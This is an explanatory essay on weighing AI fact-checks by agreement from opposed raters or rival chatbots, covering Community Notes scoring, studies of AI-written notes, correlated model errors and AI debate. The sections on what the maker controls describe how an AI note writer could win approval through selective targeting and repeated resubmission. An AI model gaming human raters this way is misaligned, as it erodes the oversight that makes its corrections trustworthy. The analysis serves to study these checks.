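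## Does agreement between opposed groups or rival AIs carry more weight?

A reader who can't tell whether a chatbot is biased can still check who else accepts its correction. Agreement from people or AIs with opposing loyalties can be strong evidence, mostly because it includes the side that had a reason to object.

### Approval from the side that loses

The chatbot's denial of the post about the senator pleases her supporters and disappoints her opponents. Suppose volunteers from both camps read the denial and the reasons given for it, then accept or reject it. Opponents accept 40% of accurate corrections like this one and 5% of inaccurate ones. Supporters accept 95% of accurate ones and 80% of inaccurate ones. The table shows how much these responses should count for a reader who gives the chatbot's own word no weight.

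| What the volunteers do | Likelihood ratio | Posterior if prior is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents accept the correction | 8 | 0.23 |
| Supporters accept it | 1.2 | 0.66 |
| Both accept it | 9.5 | 0.20 |
| Opponents reject it | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Supporters reject it | 0.25 | 0.90 |

The senator's supporters accept nearly anything that helps her, so their approval adds little to that of her opponents. We would learn much more if her supporters rejected a correction that helps her, because they would want it to be true.

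Approval from volunteers can make a correction from a distrusted AI persuasive. If the reader puts b at 0.6, the AI's denial alone lowers her belief in the post from 0.70 to 0.60. If volunteers who oppose the senator then accept the denial, her belief should fall to 0.16. She opposes the senator too, so the most informative volunteers are people on her own side.

Opponents' approval is informative because they accept right corrections eight times as often as wrong ones. A group that accepted 5% of all corrections, right or wrong, would be even harder to please, but its approval would have a ratio of 1 and so would not be evidence that a correction was right. The reader also has to know that the opponents are genuine. If a fifth of them were disguised supporters who accepted every correction, the ratio would drop from 8 to 2.2.

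### How Community Notes measures agreement

Community Notes tries to detect this kind of approval automatically. X's help page says that a note will appear on a post if "enough contributors from different points of view" rate it helpful. The scoring program codes a rating of "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. As *Community Notes by X* explains, it then models each rating as a sum of four terms:

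predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint).

The rater term adjusts for people who rate every note generously or harshly. The program infers each viewpoint from past ratings; X doesn't ask raters about their politics. In practice, negative numbers correspond roughly to the left and positive ones to the right. The program chooses all these numbers together so that its predictions fit the actual ratings as closely as possible.

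The note term is the approval that raters' viewpoints cannot explain. Suppose the overall mean is 0.3, all rater terms are zero, and viewpoints are −1 for raters on the left and +1 for raters on the right.

| Note | Average rating from the left | Average rating from the right | Note viewpoint | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular with one side | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Fairly popular with both | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.4 |

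If 80 of every 100 raters were on the left, the one-sided note would have a higher average rating than the other note, 0.74 compared with 0.70. But its note term would still be 0.2, and more votes from the left would not raise it. A note usually needs a note term of 0.40 to be displayed, and only the other note reaches that.

The real program also pulls every note term towards zero, as Li and Bakker explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026). A note with few ratings gets a lower score because it has too little support to offset this pull. Miller and colleagues report that a note needs about ten ratings in practice before it can appear. The program keeps updating scores as ratings arrive, so a displayed note can lose its helpful status and regain it (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026).

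The note term measures approval, not truth, but there is some evidence that the two are correlated. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. Wack and Warren found a displayed note on 7.0% of the questioned posts that Grok had judged false and 1.6% of those it had judged true, which allows a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio. If Grok was always right, a displayed note was about 4.4 times as likely on a false post as on a true one. If Grok was wrong about one post in ten, and its mistakes were unrelated to which posts had notes, the ratio is about 8.

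A missing note is almost no evidence of whether a post is true. On the same figures, 93% of false posts and 98.4% of true ones had no displayed note, a ratio of 0.95.

### AI notes before human raters

This system suits an AI whose makers people distrust, because the AI only proposes a correction and people with opposing views decide whether to show it. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) argues for this division of labour, but asks whether AI notes can avoid becoming another form of top-down fact-checking that lacks broad trust.

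Li and Bakker tested it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Their program used a version of Grok to gather evidence and GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and, if so, write one. The program published 1,614 notes, which X labelled as AI-written. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

| Raters | Average share rating AI notes helpful | Average share rating human notes helpful |
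|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated the AI notes higher than the human notes, but the evidence is weakest for right-leaning raters. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between individual raters and notes, AI notes scored about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale among left-leaning and neutral raters, but only about 1 point higher among right-leaning ones. When the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on one post, the ratings were equal 71% of the time. The AI note was rated higher in 54.4% of the remaining comparisons.

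Raters praised the sources in AI notes more often than those in human notes, and less often called the AI notes biased or argumentative. They called 24.0% of AI notes and 22.6% of human notes incorrect, which is not a statistically significant difference. The AI notes' advantage therefore seems to come from tone and sourcing rather than from fewer mistakes. Raters also complained more often that an AI note was unnecessary, often because the program had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

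Despite the better ratings, X displayed only 13.1% of the AI notes, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. Li and Bakker's program could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. When AI and human notes were written within an hour of each other, X displayed them at almost equal rates, 21.6% for AI notes and 22.8% for human ones.

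R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* seems to contradict this. It found that X had displayed 18.0% of 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts, compared with 8.9% of human notes. But the human notes came from the whole platform, and many were on posts that few people would see or rate. Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts, so their results are the better guide to the notes' quality.

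Neither study measured whether AI notes make people trust the AI or its maker. The nearest evidence is about trust in the people who judge the facts. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes a study by Martel and colleagues in which both Democrats and Republicans preferred experts to ordinary people as fact-checkers. But they could trust a jury of ordinary people at least as much as experts if it was large, had discussed the matter, and represented the parties equally. Community Notes raters don't deliberate together, and X doesn't balance their numbers by party, so the result supports the general idea of judgment by opposed groups more than X's version of it.

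Li and Bakker also grouped ratings by the rater's politics but not by which side each note hurt. Their results can't show how often people accept AI corrections that hurt their own side, or how often they accept wrong ones.

### What the maker still controls

Human raters don't remove the maker's influence entirely. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, reports that X runs the six AI writers that dominate Community Notes. A maker who wanted to help one party could propose notes only on the other party's falsehoods. Each displayed note would still have passed the raters and carry as much weight, but readers would see a lopsided selection. Outsiders can limit this by running their own AI writers. By June 2026, 32 AI accounts had submitted notes for volunteers to rate, though some belong to X's own program.

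A maker can also train its AI to win approval. X's program learns from notes that people found helpful, drafts up to three notes with each of two models, and submits the most promising one. It may try again after one hour and after three hours, and it deletes notes that get poor early ratings.

Most of this should improve the notes, but repeated attempts can make approval less informative. If opponents accept 40% of right corrections and 5% of wrong ones, and judge each attempt afresh, then over three attempts a right correction has a 78% chance of being accepted at least once and a wrong one has a 14% chance. The likelihood ratio falls from 8 to 5.5. Real raters would probably remember the earlier attempts, so the loss should be smaller. It would be larger if the AI got so good at neutral wording that opponents accepted more of its wrong notes.

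### Corrections that never appear

The main drawback of requiring approval from the losing side is that many true corrections never get it. In the example, opponents reject 60% of them. On a bitterly disputed claim, they might accept only 4% of right corrections and 0.5% of wrong ones. They would still be 8 times as likely to accept a right correction as a wrong one, but readers would hardly ever see their approval.

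DiResta gives an example from the Los Angeles mayoral election. An influencer posted screenshots of changing vote counts on the Associated Press website as evidence that the election was being rigged against the candidate Spencer Pratt, and Elon Musk amplified the allegations. The Associated Press, California's governor and law enforcement officials all disputed the story. Both people and AI programs wrote notes, but none got enough agreement to appear.

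A note can also lose its approval. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that corrected a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy and earned helpful status in about three hours. The account that had posted the story then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers to its Telegram channel to vote the note down, and the note lost its status after about a day. Investigators found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and another. For reasons like this, Meta's Oversight Board advises against introducing community notes during conflicts, when armed groups or governments may try to manipulate the ratings.

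Notes are also rare and slow to appear. Wack and Warren found a displayed note on only 3.3% of 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to check. The median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok, which typically answered in about a minute. AI writers can produce more notes, but volunteers still have to rate them, and 54% of the notes without a verdict in June 2026 had fewer than ten ratings. X's program helps by using volunteers' time efficiently. According to Miller and colleagues, its notes received only 22% of the ratings but made up about half of the displayed notes.

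Another limit is that X refuses to display notes that defend a post. Wack and Warren's sample included 2,981 such notes. Raters found them helpful more often than notes that criticised posts (60.6% of ratings against 50.0%), but X displayed none of them. Readers therefore never see the senator's supporters admit in a note that a damaging story about her is true.

Zhou and Hou's projections suggested that Grok was drawing people away from Community Notes. Indicator reports that Renault and colleagues also saw a drop in proposed notes and suspect that people are using AI instead. But Bobek and colleagues found that a request to Grok about a post did not predict later note activity on that post. These findings are compatible, because people could lose the habit of writing notes without specifically avoiding posts that Grok has checked.

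People kept writing notes after X admitted AI writers. R Street Institute counted about 54,000 to 70,000 human notes a month from September 2025 to March 2026, with no sign that AI writers were displacing people. Displayed notes, including those written by AI, rose by 86% in the year after the change. Losing raters is the greater danger, because without them an AI note is just another statement by the AI.

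### When rival AIs agree

A reader who can't wait seven hours for a note can put the same question to a rival AI. Suppose she thinks that, if biased, her usual chatbot would favour the senator's party and the rival would favour the other party. She thinks each has a 60% chance of being biased and would be right 95% of the time if unbiased.

Her chatbot denies the post with probability 0.98 if it is false and 0.62 if it is true. The rival would confirm the post if biased, so it denies it with probability 0.38 if it is false and 0.02 if it is true. If their mistakes are independent, the likelihood ratio when both deny it is

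(0.98 × 0.38) / (0.62 × 0.02) = 30.

Now suppose the two AIs always make the same mistakes when unbiased, perhaps because they rely on the same news reports. If the rival denies the post, it must be unbiased and have judged the post false. Her chatbot will then certainly deny it too, either because it is biased or because it judges the evidence as the rival does. Its denial therefore adds no evidence, and the ratio is 19, the same as for the rival alone.

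| What the AIs say | Likelihood ratio | Posterior if prior is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Her chatbot denies the post, rival not asked | 1.6 | 0.60 |
| The rival denies it, her chatbot not asked | 19 | 0.11 |
| Both deny it, independent mistakes | 30 | 0.07 |
| Both deny it, shared mistakes | 19 | 0.11 |
| Her chatbot denies it, the rival confirms it | 1 | 0.70 |

As with the volunteers, nearly all the weight comes from the side the correction hurts, so the reader would do almost as well to ask only the rival. If the AIs disagree in the way their biases would predict, she learns nothing about the post. That will happen often, because the two AIs would both deny a false post only about 37% of the time.

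She also has to be right about the direction of the rival's bias. If she allows a 10% chance that any bias in the rival runs the same way as her chatbot's, their agreement has a ratio of 8.7 if the two make mistakes independently and 7.7 if they share mistakes. Doubt about the direction of the bias lowers the ratio more here than shared mistakes do. Grok and ChatGPT are the most obvious pair to try, since Forum AI's 2026 audit found that their biased answers mostly leaned in opposite directions, but either could lean the other way on a particular topic.

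### Shared mistakes

Shared mistakes matter much more to someone who trusts both AIs, because she might otherwise treat their agreement as nearly conclusive. The next table covers the case where neither AI is biased and each is right 95% of the time.

| If one AI wrongly denies a true claim, chance that the other does too | Likelihood ratio when both deny a claim |
|---|---|
| 0.05 (independent mistakes) | 361 |
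| 0.3 | 61 |
| 0.6 | 31 |
| 1 | 19 |

Research on other tasks suggests that AI models' mistakes are far from independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, wrong answers picked at random would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies.

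The 60% figure does not belong in the table, because two AIs that both get a true-or-false question wrong always give the same answer. To fill in the table for political claims, researchers would need to know how often one AI repeats another's mistake. Rates of agreement are not enough, because two AIs can agree when both are right or when both are wrong. For example, Perplexity agreed with about four fifths of the clear Grok verdicts that Wack and Warren rechecked, but that rate includes any mistakes the two AIs shared.

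Glauser cites an early version of Renault and colleagues' research in which Grok and Perplexity judged true 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes had called misleading. If the notes were right and the AIs' mistakes were independent, both AIs would wrongly judge about 6% of these posts true. A much higher figure would be evidence that the mistakes were not independent.

AIs from rival companies can share mistakes because they read the same pages. DiResta found that many state and local government sites block automated visitors, so her program often has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker publishes what an election official has already said. Other AIs blocked from those sites will depend on the same few articles, and an error in one article can mislead them all. Li and Bakker's program shows how easily models from two companies can rely on the same evidence, since GPT-5-mini judged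 each post using what Grok had found.

The reader can reduce this risk by asking each AI what it relied on. Two denials based on the same newspaper story are little better than one, but denials are closer to independent if one is based on the official attendance record and the other on the senator's travel schedule.

### AI debates before human judges

A reader can have two AIs argue opposite sides and judge the debate herself, instead of asking them for verdicts. This could solve the problem of the chatbot that searches for facts against the expenses story. If one AI presents every fact against the story and the other presents every fact for it, she will see all ten facts. Seven will count against the story if it is false and only three if it is true, so she can tell whether the story is true without trusting either AI.

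Both AIs have to be free to present everything they find. If each may present only three facts, the debate ends with three facts on each side whether or not the story is true.

Experiments suggest that debate helps human judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two AIs read a text and argue for different answers to questions about it. Judges who could not read the text then answered correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had no help. Making the debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate. The better a single AI is at arguing, the less its success in persuading people shows that it is right. But when it faces an equally skilled opponent, the true answer seems to be easier to defend.

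Questions about a text with a known answer are much less contentious than political ones. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19 and climate change, and judges with either mainstream or sceptical views. Judges who heard two AIs argue opposite sides were up to 10 percentage points more accurate than judges who consulted a single AI. Those with mainstream views gained the most, up to 15 points. Sceptics who initially misjudged the claims improved by about 5 points.

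The people with the most to learn from the debates therefore gained less. They may have found the arguments against their views unconvincing, or distrusted the sources behind them. The experimenters assigned each AI a side, so the judges were not comparing products whose makers they associated with rival parties. Nobody yet knows whether a conservative would give more weight to ChatGPT's case after hearing Grok argue against it.

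An assigned debater will argue for its side whether or not that side is right, so the fact that it does so is not evidence. A concession carries more weight because it hurts the debater's own side. For example, if the AI defending the post about the senator admits that the official record contradicts the post, the reader has reason to believe the admission, and she can check the record to confirm it.
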